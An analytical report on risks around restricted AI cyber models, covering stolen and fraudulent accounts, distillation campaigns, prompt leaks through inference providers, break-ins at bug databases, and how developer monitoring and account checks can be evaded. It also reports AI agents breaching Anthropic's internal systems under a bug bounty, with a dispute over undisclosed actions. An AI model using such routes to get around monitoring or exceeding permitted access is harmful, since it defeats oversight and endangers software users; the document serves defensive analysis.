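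Thieves search for AI keys automatically. A security researcher, hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, describes decoy servers that held fake keys to Amazon's cloud. Over six days from 29 August, one operator stole 53 of the keys. Within ten seconds of each theft, the operator tried the key on the cheapest model in Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. The operator's script also searched for files where developers keep OpenAI and Anthropic keys, while posing as the web crawlers of well-known AI companies.

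Most stolen keys wouldn't give access to a restricted model, because the developer also has to approve the account behind them. But a thief who collects thousands of keys doesn't need to know in advance which ones belong to approved organisations. Anthropic reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that attackers have misused credentials stolen from its business customers. The security company Sophos (2026) lists logins connected to companies' AI services as a target for theft. It also found people on criminal forums claiming that prompts and AI-generated data may be taken during other attacks, though criminals have reasons to exaggerate what they have.

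Other people search for AI services that don't require a login. Enterprise Security Tech describes a campaign that began on 28 December, in which two internet addresses contacted more than 70 AI services and opened over 80,000 sessions in eleven days. The messages were simple, such as "hi" or a trivia question, but the replies were enough to show which model was answering and whether access to it was restricted. A search like this could find a supplier's forgotten test system without anyone having to guess its name.

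An outsider can also apply under a false identity. The best evidence of large-scale use of false accounts comes from distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. TechInformed reported that request metadata linked the DeepSeek activity to specific researchers at the company. Opening an account with a public service is much easier than passing a review for a cyber programme, but Anthropic aims to review lowest-tier applications within a few days, which leaves little time to expose a well-prepared fake.

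An approved user may share a login with colleagues or sell access to it. A reseller can send many customers' requests through one account, so that the developer sees a single busy customer. The Dragos study shows that people resell access to ordinary models. There is much less evidence that people sell accounts with restricted cyber access, and the Mythos Preview group apparently didn't pay for its access.

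### Two million prompts with bait in them

Anyone who handles a request to an AI model can usually read it. A prompt that asks a model to confirm or repair a flaw contains the relevant code and often describes the flaw, so an AI service that leaks prompts can reveal the flaw even if the model is not a restricted one.

To test what happens to secrets in prompts, HD Moore's team at Dragos, which protects industrial systems, sent about two million prompts containing unique secrets to widely used AI services between July and November 2026 (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). The secrets included keys to an empty Amazon account, server passwords, web addresses and references to private code. The team used each secret once, with one provider, and controlled the systems on which anyone would try it (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). An attempt to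 use a secret therefore showed which provider's copy had leaked.

Intruders had broken into at least three providers, the first in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Dragos*. The news site anoni.net reports in *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) that at one provider the intruders took every request the team had sent during several short periods, and that somebody tried some of the keys within hours.

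At the other two, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention, which means the provider should not routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. The setting can't protect a prompt from an intruder who copies it as it arrives.

On one kind of marketplace, the seller with the lowest price handles the customer's request and can read and keep the prompt without breaking in. The sellers Dragos traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to the team's test servers.

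A Chinese AI lab's systems also extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts that the team sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked as private. This may not have been theft. MiniMax, replying to a report by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, said that its security software had saved web addresses from some forwarded requests and opened some of them. It said that, apart from those visits, it had found no disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties. But opening an address that leads to an unprotected bug report is enough to expose the finding.

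OpenRouter removed three providers after its own investigation. According to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it also stopped offering 125 model connections as free of data retention, some only as a precaution. The research showed no break-in at OpenRouter itself.

The study can't measure what share of prompts are stolen, because a thief who reads a prompt without using the bait key goes undetected. Theft of a flaw's description would also go undetected, even if an attacker acted on it. However, the thieves went after keys and passwords, and there is no sign that they were looking for unpatched flaws. They could easily start, since a language model can sort through stolen prompts at little cost.

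The study is also not evidence that anyone stole prompts to Mythos or OpenAI's cyber models. A leak is more likely after a Glasswing or Daybreak member reports a flaw. For example, the maintainer of a small open-source library might paste the report into a cheap coding assistant to get help with the fix. The assistant may send the prompt through an intermediary to whichever provider is cheapest that day, and every company that handles it can read the full text. Anthropic's contract with the original finder doesn't bind any of these companies.

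Dragos recommends that teams choose their own provider and avoid resale marketplaces. Teams can also remove the intermediaries by running a model on their own machines. The cheapest complete machine on the company's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks most teams should run models locally only for their most sensitive work. Many unpaid maintainers couldn't justify the expense, and a machine of that size can't run the largest open models.

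### What remains after the account is closed

At OpenAI's cost per Linux kernel exploit, an intruder who spent $50,000 of a recipient's credit would get 39 exploits. An intruder would probably do worse than OpenAI's staff. But even after the developer closed the account, each exploit would keep working on a target machine until the machine's owner installed a fix.

An intruder who uses the account to train another model gets a longer-lasting benefit. In a 10 June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba's AI lab, Qwen, of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Lawfare reports that Anthropic warned in the letter that this would help Chinese companies match Mythos Preview's cyber abilities.

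Anthropic competes with Alibaba, and there is no public evidence that these accounts reached Mythos Preview. It is also unclear how much training on answers to other kinds of question improves a model's hacking skill. A stolen Glasswing account would supply better training material, because Mythos Preview answers requests about attacks more fully. But millions of requests through one account would be hard to hide, and training the new model would take more time. A thief with two weeks of access would probably do better to use Mythos Preview directly to find flaws.

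The worst case is theft of the weights, the numbers learned in training that a computer needs to run the model. A thief could then train away the model's safeguards and run it without monitoring. The developer couldn't revoke the thief's access, so the capability's effective window would close permanently with respect to that thief. Recipients of a restricted model never hold its weights, so a thief would have to steal them from the developer or from a cloud company that runs the model. The thief would also need many expensive chips, and the stolen copy would gradually fall behind the developer's newer models.

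### Checking who is using the model

Developers check applicants' identities before granting access, and the stricter login rules that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced this autumn make approved accounts harder to steal. A hardware key is a small device that proves its presence only to the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture anything a thief could reuse. The key doesn't protect a session token copied after login, and it can't stop an owner from willingly sharing access.

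It is unclear whether either measure would have prevented the Mythos Preview case. The contractor was apparently a real person with permission to use Anthropic's systems, but nothing limited which models that permission covered.

For access by programs, the security company Red Canary favours keys that expire quickly and allow only a narrow set of actions. A key that lasts an hour will have expired by the time someone buys it on a forum the next day, but it would have worked for the thief in the decoy experiment, who tried each key within ten seconds.

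A developer can also limit what an account may do. A hospital that only investigates incidents doesn't need a model that writes exploits, and Anthropic's tiers partly reflect this. Restricting each recipient to its own software would be stricter but hard to enforce, because it is rarely clear from code who owns it, and a bank has good reason to examine the same open-source library that an attacker would. Spending limits are easier to enforce. If a team normally uses $500 of computing a day and the developer blocks use above $2,000, the intruder with a $50,000 budget would need 25 days to spend it.

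Monitoring has to cover who is making the requests and how accounts compare, as well as what the requests are about. The Discord group said that it built websites to avoid attention, so a system that looked only for hacking would have missed it, but checking each user against a list of approved users would have caught it. In the Alibaba case, 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days come to about 26 per account per day, which is normal for a person at work, so the pattern is visible only when someone compares the accounts.

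### Logs that customers don't want to hand over

Anthropic introduced the 30-day retention rule with Fable 5 because, it says, it needs to compare sessions and accounts. It also says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

Many companies disliked the rule, especially in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. Security teams have a particularly strong objection, because their prompts contain private source code and unfixed flaws. A month of such prompts from hundreds of organisations would be extremely valuable to a spy. But without them, the developer is less likely to notice a spy using one of the accounts.

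On 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks and the use of stolen logins. They send any alerts to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads the conversations. More than 100 customers helped design the system. OpenAI had announced its own version, Private Safety Processing, in August, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026).

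The arrangement avoids gathering everyone's findings in one place, but it makes each customer responsible for guarding its own records. An intruder with enough rights in a customer's cloud account might be able to read or delete them. It is unclear how well Anthropic can compare accounts across customers when their records are kept separately, which matters most for campaigns like the one it attributes to Alibaba. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention, so for those months Anthropic gives up some of the monitoring it had called necessary.

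The customer also has to deal with the alerts, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now has to find staff for this. A large bank can, but a small water company may leave an alert unread over a weekend.

A customer's own reviewer knows better than Anthropic whether a strange request came from a colleague on a new project. But the reviewer could be the person misusing the account, much as Williams oversaw the inquiry into his own thefts at Trenchant. For the restricted cyber models, it would be safer to send each alert to two people at the customer and, if neither answers, to notify Anthropic without revealing the alert's contents.

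## State theft from security researchers, security firms and bug databases

An attacker can benefit from a restricted model without logging in to it, by stealing its results from researchers' laptops, security companies' files or bug databases. Hackers have broken into all three, and in several cases the victims or outside investigators blamed a government.

### The value of other people's findings

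Searching a program for flaws involves discarding false alarms and working out which of the remaining bugs matter. A thief who copies a bug database gets the results of that work for many flaws at once. The entries often include a severity rating and a proof of concept, and the thief can sort them by product. A spy agency that breaks into a database pays nothing per flaw, unlike the broker that bought from Williams.

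The victim still has the original files, so nothing seems to be missing. One download can end defenders' head start on hundreds of flaws at once, while the people writing the fixes still believe they have time.

Theft, like an insider's sale, helps attackers most while they lack a comparable model. Even once they have one, stealing confirmed flaws spares them the checking that slows defenders.

### North Korea's approaches to researchers

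In January 2021 Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government-backed hackers, described a North Korean campaign against researchers who look for software flaws. The hackers ran several Twitter accounts and a research blog, where they wrote about publicly known flaws and published guest posts by real researchers who didn't know who they were dealing with. They also posted a video of a supposedly working exploit. When viewers called it fake, the hackers used a second account to insist it was real.

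Once the hackers had a reputation, they asked researchers to collaborate. Anyone who agreed received a programming project containing exploit code and a hidden program. When the researcher built the project, the hidden program ran and contacted the hackers' servers. The blog also infected some visitors, even though they were running fully updated versions of Windows 10 and Chrome.

The hackers were willing to use a zero-day on such targets. In February 2021 the South Korean security company ENKI reported receiving a file that exploited a previously unknown flaw in Internet Explorer, which Microsoft fixed in March. Google later linked the flaw to the same group, which by then had also set up a website for a fake security company.

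Google reported another campaign in September 2023. In one case, the hackers spent months talking to a researcher on X about shared interests, then moved to an encrypted messaging app and sent a file that used at least one zero-day in a popular program. The malware checked whether it was running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers use to examine suspicious files. It then sent the hackers a screenshot and information about the computer. The hackers also offered a free tool that downloaded debugging information for people who take programs apart. The tool worked, but it could also download and run any code the hackers chose.

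The choice of targets suggests that the hackers wanted unpublished flaws and exploits, but Google didn't name any that they obtained. The two campaigns are good evidence that researchers are targets, but it's hard to estimate from them how much researchers have lost.

More recent campaigns have used the same bait against a wider audience. In January 2025 the security company Trend Micro found a fake proof of concept on GitHub for a Windows flaw. It was copied from a genuine one and stole information from anyone who ran it. In December 2025 Kaspersky described a similar campaign aimed at students and beginners. Neither company blamed a government for the campaign it described.

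The bait works because researchers have to run strangers' code to do their job. AI programmes now put many more people in that position, since a maintainer who gets a report with a proof of concept has to run it to see whether the flaw is real. A thief could send a false report whose proof of concept infects the maintainer's computer, and then read the genuine reports stored there. Running the code on a separate machine with no access to other findings would limit the damage, but a volunteer may not have one.

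### Mozilla, Microsoft, FireEye and F5

Mozilla has given the most exact description of such a theft. In September 2015 it disclosed that someone had broken into a privileged account on Bugzilla, its bug tracker, whose owner had reused a password exposed in another website's data breach. The intruder viewed about 185 non-public bugs, including 53 severe security flaws, 22 minor ones and 110 bugs that were private for other reasons.

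When the intruder read about the 53 severe flaws, Mozilla had already fixed 43 of them in the released version of Firefox. The intruder knew about two of the other ten for less than a week before Mozilla fixed them, five for between 7 and 36 days, and three for 131, 157 and 335 days. Somebody used one of the ten in an advertisement on a Russian news site to search visitors' computers for files and upload them. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 6 August 2015. It had no evidence of attacks with the others, though somebody could have used them against a few people without being noticed.

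In October 2017 Reuters reported, citing five former employees, that a hacking group had broken into Microsoft's internal database of unfixed flaws in early 2013. Microsoft had not disclosed the theft. The database had little protection beyond a password. Microsoft compared the stolen flaws with later attacks on other organisations and found that attackers had used some of them, but concluded that the attackers could have learned of them elsewhere. Three of the former employees thought the study had too little data to support that conclusion. The number of flaws in the database isn't public.

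In December 2020 the security company FireEye disclosed that intruders had copied the software its staff used to test customers' defences. Morris and Hackett (2021) recount in *After SolarWinds* that FireEye traced the break-in to Orion, a widely used network-management program in which the intruders had planted spyware. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. FireEye said that the stolen tools contained no zero-days, so it could publish more than 300 rules for detecting and blocking them without revealing an unfixed flaw.

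F5 makes BIG-IP, equipment that directs and filters traffic for many large organisations. On 15 October 2025 it disclosed that hackers working for a government had copied part of BIG-IP's source code, together with information about flaws it hadn't yet fixed or announced. F5 said it knew of no critical flaws among these and no attacks using them. It had discovered the intrusion on 9 August, and the US Justice Department had allowed it to delay the announcement. During the delay F5 could finish its fixes without alerting other attackers, but customers didn't know that hackers already had details of the flaws.

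| Organisation | How long the intruders had access | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | About a year, possibly two | New passwords and two-factor logins for privileged users; fewer people with broad access |
| Microsoft | Not public | Fixes, probably within months; a separate network and stricter logins for the database |
| FireEye | Up to about nine months, judging by when the infected Orion updates began | Public detection rules within the day |
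| F5 | At least 12 months, according to Bloomberg | 44 fixes on the day of the announcement; a US order giving federal agencies a week to install the main ones |

Only FireEye and F5 blamed a government. Mozilla didn't identify its intruder, and specialists disagreed about whether a state backed the group that broke into Microsoft. For defender-only programmes, the length of the intrusions matters more than who was behind them. An intruder who stays in a bug tracker for a year can read each new finding as it arrives, perhaps for the whole defender-only period.

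Quick repair also greatly reduced what the Mozilla thief gained, because about 81% of the severe flaws were already n-days when the thief read them. Collections of flaws found by AI don't yet have the protection of quick repair.

### The stock of unfixed AI findings

By the latest count, Project Glasswing has found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) puts the total at more than 100,000. Both totals include all the flaws discovered, whether or not they are still secret, and partners have presumably fixed many of them.

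Anthropic reports that by 2 November its models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic or the firms had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, including 3,225 that Anthropic sent without the firms' review. To Anthropic's knowledge, the maintainers had patched 629.

A thief who copied the records of all the reported flaws that day would therefore have found fixes for only about 12% of them. The comparison with Mozilla is rough, because some direct reports are false alarms and maintainers can repair a flaw without telling anyone. But the backlog also includes flaws that no maintainer has been told about. The outside firms had confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than Anthropic had reported through them. Some of these may have been duplicates, but Anthropic says many real flaws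 are still waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

The stock is also growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that between 8 September and 2 November Anthropic added 11,813 candidates, while the number of entries marked as fixed in its public ledger rose by 15, to 217. Over the same period, entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670, so other people already know about part of the stock. VulnCheck sells data about flaws and has criticised Glasswing from the start. The ledger also seems to lag behind Anthropic's own count of 629 patches.

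A thief would do better to start with the findings that the outside firms have confirmed and rated than with the unchecked candidates, many of which may not be real vulnerabilities. VulnCheck notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automated scanning service weren't vulnerabilities. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and hadn't yet assessed the other nine.

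These firms give intruders more places to steal from. Anthropic uses six of them, and if they have split the work equally, each has handled more than 1,000 findings. An intruder who found Anthropic too well defended could try the weakest of the six.

The public ledger is of little use to a thief. Until Anthropic reports a flaw to the maintainer, the entry contains only a hash and a date. It then also gives the severity, but it doesn't name the project or the type of flaw until the disclosure period ends.

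### The US government's clearinghouse

In July 2026 the US government also began accepting reports of flaws found with AI, through a clearinghouse that President Trump had ordered the month before, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*.

A national clearinghouse could spare maintainers duplicate reports when, for example, Anthropic, OpenAI and an independent researcher all find the same flaw. It could also recognize that a flaw affects power companies and hospitals, and ask for a quick repair. But to do this it would have to collect details from many finders, which could make it a more valuable target than any one company's database.

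Some fifty security specialists raised this objection in an open letter in October 2023. A draft of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would have required manufacturers to tell authorities within 24 hours about unfixed flaws that attackers were using, and the letter warned that this would give dozens of agencies access to what amounted to a live database of unfixed flaws. The EU kept the reporting requirement but allowed national authorities to delay passing on a report in exceptional cases. The worry applies even more to flaws that no attacker is known to be using, because a thief could be the first to exploit them.

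Finders also have to trust the government to pass every flaw on. American agencies sometimes keep flaws for their own operations, and the exploit behind WannaCry came from the National Security Agency. A company that suspected an agency might keep the flaws it reported would have a reason to report late or leave out detail.

The clearinghouse would be a less attractive target if it kept only what it needs to direct a report: the product, the severity and a contact at the company that holds the details. Staff couldn't reliably spot duplicates from so little. Hashes of the descriptions wouldn't help, because two finders would describe the same flaw in different words, so the hashes would differ. The clearinghouse could collect and compare the names of the affected files or functions, but a thief who stole them would still know where to look.

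### Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic

AI developers are also targets. In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) relays the story from the Washington Post, which had seen a draft of Cathedral's report. The agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through flaws in other companies' business software. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses.

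Cathedral says it reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Some of the messages discussed advanced AI models, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts at customers and partners and some basic user account records. It said that they didn't reach source code, model weights or conversations with Claude, and that they had spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software.

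The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and broke the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, a security executive at the AI company Cognition who reviewed the report for the Post, thought the researchers had found a major problem. He said connected outside software is a general risk but that Anthropic could have managed it better, according to 凤凰网.

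The main concern for a bug database is whether the agents could have reached unpatched findings, which neither company mentions in its quoted statements. Anthropic may well keep them in a system that the agents never touched. But people discuss their work in meetings and on Slack, and a single message can contain a whole finding. The list of business contacts could also help a hacker befriend engineers at Glasswing partners, as the North Koreans befriended researchers.

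Anthropic responded much faster than the victims of the earlier thefts. Its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it, and it found no sign that anyone else had used the same route. However, Cathedral had a reason to report what it found, while a spy would have tried to stay hidden. Even a same-day response may come too late to stop someone from copying a text database.

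### One database or many

A company with one central database can guard it well, restrict who reads it and watch for unusual downloads, but a thief who gets past these protections gets everything. Storing findings separately with each maintainer limits how much any single theft can expose. Anthropic has reported an average of between seven and eight flaws per project, so a thief who broke into one maintainer's account would typically get a handful, while one who broke into Anthropic might get thousands.

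But scattered storage leaves many badly guarded targets. If each of the 680 projects has a 1% chance of a break-in over a year, the expected loss is about 51 of the 5,087 findings, the same as for a single database with a 1% chance. If volunteers' accounts are five times as likely to be broken into, the expected loss is five times as large, but a single theft of thousands of findings remains very unlikely. A spy who wants flaws in one particular product may prefer scattered storage, because the product's maker has the findings, as F5 did.

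Maintainers need the details of their own flaws even if those details are also stored centrally, so a central copy adds to the risk from the scattered ones. Once a maintainer has confirmed a flaw, the finder could delete the proof of concept and keep only a short description and a hash. But that makes coordination harder if the maintainer loses the report or someone has to warn other projects that share the code. The finder also needs a way to test the fix, since fixes are often incomplete.

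AI makes it more practical to delete proof-of-concept code, because a model that found a flaw can probably rebuild the code from a short description at little cost. An attacker with a comparable model could do the same, so deletion protects users mainly while attackers lack such a model.

Encryption lets the finder keep the details of a finding. It protects them if a thief takes a disk or backup, but not if the thief logs in as a real user, as Mozilla's intruder did. A separate key for each case would help more, because a stolen account could then open only the cases its owner was working on. Someone still has to compare cases to find duplicates and shared code, but a small team could do that on a machine with no connection to the company's chat, sales or personnel software.

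Holding findings for less time also shrinks the stock of secret flaws. If a company reports 40 flaws a day and keeps each secret for 90 days, it holds 3,600 secret flaws at any time. If it keeps each secret for 30 days, it holds 1,200. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that, for flaws reported from 1 January 2027, the company will wait 30 days instead of 90 before disclosing those of high or critical severity, and 45 days for the rest. It will make exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

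Anthropic says it shortened the deadline because it can no longer expect a flaw to stay private for months, as other models increasingly find the same ones. The shorter deadline is more doubtful as a defence against theft. A theft may never happen, and it gives the details to one attacker, while publishing an unfixed flaw certainly gives them to all. The shorter deadline therefore protects users from theft only if it makes maintainers fix flaws sooner. Anthropic tries to help them by sending a patch or workaround with its reports where it can. It is also giving maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that have already passed the old deadline.

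The deadline also starts only when Anthropic reports a flaw, so it doesn't cover confirmed findings that are still unreported. Anthropic agrees on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending them large numbers of reports. This avoids overloading the maintainers but leaves the remaining findings on Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could hold fewer of them by searching more slowly, or by searching first in projects that have people ready to write the fixes. Some flaws would then stay undiscovered for longer, and an attacker might find them first.

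## What announcements give away, and independent rediscovery

Attackers can benefit from a defender's search without breaking into its bug database. They can learn from a public announcement that a search will find flaws, how to run it and where to start, even if the announcement describes none. They can also find the same flaws independently, however well the defender keeps its secrets.

### How hints narrow a search

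Suppose an attacker is looking for a particular flaw in one of ten programs, each with 1,000 source files. The attacker runs a language model on one file at a time, at $20 a run. The model finds the flaw in only one out of four runs on the right file, so the attacker has to go through the files about four times. If the attacker can tell the model which class of flaw to look for, its success rate doubles in this example.

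| What the attacker knows | Files to search | Times through the files | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the ten programs has the flaw | 10,000 | 4 | $800,000 |
| Also which program | 1,000 | 4 | $80,000 |
| Also which component | 100 | 4 | $8,000 |
| Also the class of flaw | 100 | 2 | $4,000 |
| Also which file | 1 | 2 | $40 |

Learning that models can find such flaws at all doesn't shrink the search, but without that knowledge the attacker might never start.

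The price per run is realistic. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost Anthropic under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but the paper cautions that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. An attacker who learns which file contains the flaw has much of that hindsight.

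The example overstates how much hints help an attacker who would accept any serious flaw. That attacker could search any one of the ten programs and use whatever they found.

### What Anthropic described and withheld

Carlini and colleagues published their technical post on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. It showed how much better Mythos Preview was than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the test.

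Anthropic also explained in the post that it hadn't trained the model specifically to do this. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. For a rival lab, this may be the most useful information in the post, because it suggests that building a better general model is enough.

Anthropic also described its search method. It gave the model an isolated copy of a program and a short request to find a vulnerability, started with the files most likely to contain one, and had a second copy of the model check each report. Specialists probably learned little from this. The security company AISLE says it had already built a very similar system, and by April it had found over 180 confirmed flaws.

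Anthropic held back the details of over 99% of the flaws because nobody had patched them yet, but it hinted at some of them. Without naming the products, it mentioned flaws in popular encryption libraries that let an attacker forge certificates, and a way to get past a smartphone's lock screen. It also reported that after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview hadn't managed to exploit any flaws over a network, but had built nearly a dozen exploits for people who already had an account on the machine. An attacker could learn from this which kind of flaw to try first.

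One much narrower hint concerned a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' simulated computers apart. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, which prevents most memory errors, but the flaw was in code where the programmers had bypassed that protection. Few widely used monitors fit this description, and only a small part of each one's code bypasses the protection.

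On the same day, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) announced a flaw in Firecracker, Amazon's open-source monitor, that fits what Anthropic described. The flaw later appeared on Anthropic's list of findings. This doesn't prove the two descriptions concern the same flaw. If they do, Anthropic's hint was useful for a few hours at most before Amazon's bulletin revealed much more.

### What the hashes prove

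Anthropic promised to replace each hash in the post with the document itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Nobody can feasibly write a different document with the same hash, so readers can then check that Anthropic had the document in April. Until then a hash proves very little, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the files could be empty.

A hash also hides only what outsiders can't guess. If Anthropic had hashed just the name of the file with the flaw, an attacker could hash every file name in the program and look for a match. A long report is safe from this kind of guessing, and adding random characters would protect a short one.

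By 2 November Anthropic's public ledger contained 7,349 hashes. With so many, a company could later reveal the findings that turned out to be right and quietly drop the rest. Anthropic makes this harder by leaving withdrawn entries in the ledger. The ledger's dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day it computed or posted the hash. To prove when Anthropic had a finding, an outsider needs a copy of the ledger saved at the time.

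### Cheaper models and the largest hint

AISLE soon tested how much of Mythos Preview's work cheaper models could do. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight of them the function that contained a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. Anthropic's main example of an exploit written without human help had used this flaw. All eight found it, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model explained it fully, another explained it partly, and the other six missed the central mistake.

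At a reader's suggestion, Fort also gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. They wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time. This makes the perfect score on the original function less impressive, since a model that calls everything vulnerable would also get a perfect score. At the same rate, the models would raise about 6,700 false alarms on a program with 10,000 safe functions, though one function is far too small a sample to estimate a rate.

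Critics objected mainly to the hints. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AISLE told the models which code to examine and what kind of mistake to look for. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to distinguishing a needle from a single straw. In the example above, AISLE's models started in the bottom row of the table. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve without help, but argues that a well-designed system picks out promising functions by itself.

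AISLE then built such a system. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner searches whole codebases without hand-picked extracts and repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, again with very small models. But AISLE already knew that the program contained a flaw a model could find. New discoveries are better evidence because nobody can give hints about an unknown flaw. Among the flaws fixed in FreeBSD's April security updates, AISLE says it found three and Anthropic found two, or three each if Anthropic's main example from late March is included.

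The flaw in that example may have been easier to find than it looked. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* notes that MIT had fixed the same flaw in its own version of the code in 2007, and argues that Mythos Preview had simply memorized the fix from its training data. This is hard to prove or disprove, but the fix had been public for almost two decades, so a person comparing MIT's code with FreeBSD's could have found the flaw without AI.

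According to the same critic, Carlini replied that the achievement was the exploit, which AISLE's tests barely cover. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. AISLE asked the models it tested how they would fit an exploit into the limited space that the FreeBSD flaw allows. None came up with Mythos Preview's solution, but several suggested alternatives, which AISLE didn't test.

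Holmwood's $300 Windows exploit is sometimes grouped with these results, but he started from Microsoft's patch, which is a larger hint than any announcement.

Anthropic's announcement revealed little about easy flaws that attackers couldn't have found with models they already had. Defenders' head start in finding such flaws was probably short or nonexistent. It was longer for subtle flaws, like the one in OpenBSD, and for writing exploits.

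### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 produced very different estimates of how often flaws are rediscovered. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had kept secret. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose 5.7% of such flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, and put the figure between 15% and 20%.

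Each estimate may be right for the flaws it covers. Skilled attackers had chosen to keep the RAND flaws, which were probably harder to find than most. Browsers attract many reward-seeking researchers, who search the same code with similar tools. Neither study could count people who found a flaw and kept quiet, so both figures are probably too low.

Even the lower rate matters when a company holds many findings. If it keeps 1,000 flaws secret for 180 days and nothing leaks, other people will find about 29 of them at RAND's rate, and about 104 at a rate of 20%. Many second finders just report the flaw again, which doesn't help attackers. But Google Project Zero (2019) wrote that it had growing evidence of attackers finding or acquiring the same flaws as defenders, and gave this as a reason for its disclosure deadlines.

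AI seems to have made rediscovery much more common. In May, Tarreau (2026) reported in *Documentation*, a discussion on the Linux kernel's mailing list, that the security team was getting up to three reports of the same flaw within two days. Two days later he added that the team had seen about one duplicate a day the previous week. In March, Tarreau had said that the team received five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. These figures suggest that between 10% and 20% of reports were duplicates, though the total had probably risen by May, which would make the share smaller. Still, these flaws were being rediscovered within days, while the 2017 studies measured rediscovery over a year.

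The Linux figures come from people using widely available tools on the same code, so they don't show how often those tools find flaws that took a restricted model to discover. That rate should start low and rise as public models improve, so a developer can't assume a flaw will stay secret for the next three months just because it stayed secret for the first three.

### The Linux rule on bugs found with AI

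On 6 May Linus Torvalds argued that bugs found with standard AI tools don't belong on a private list, because they are "pretty much by definition" not secret. He added that secrecy only makes them harder to handle. People who report to a private list can't see each other's reports, so they keep sending in the same flaw.

Tarreau mostly agreed, but called the claim "only 99.9% true". He said that luck and the way a person works with the tool also matter, so someone might find a flaw that nobody else would. He wanted to leave room for such cases, though he admitted that most people who think they have done something exceptional haven't.

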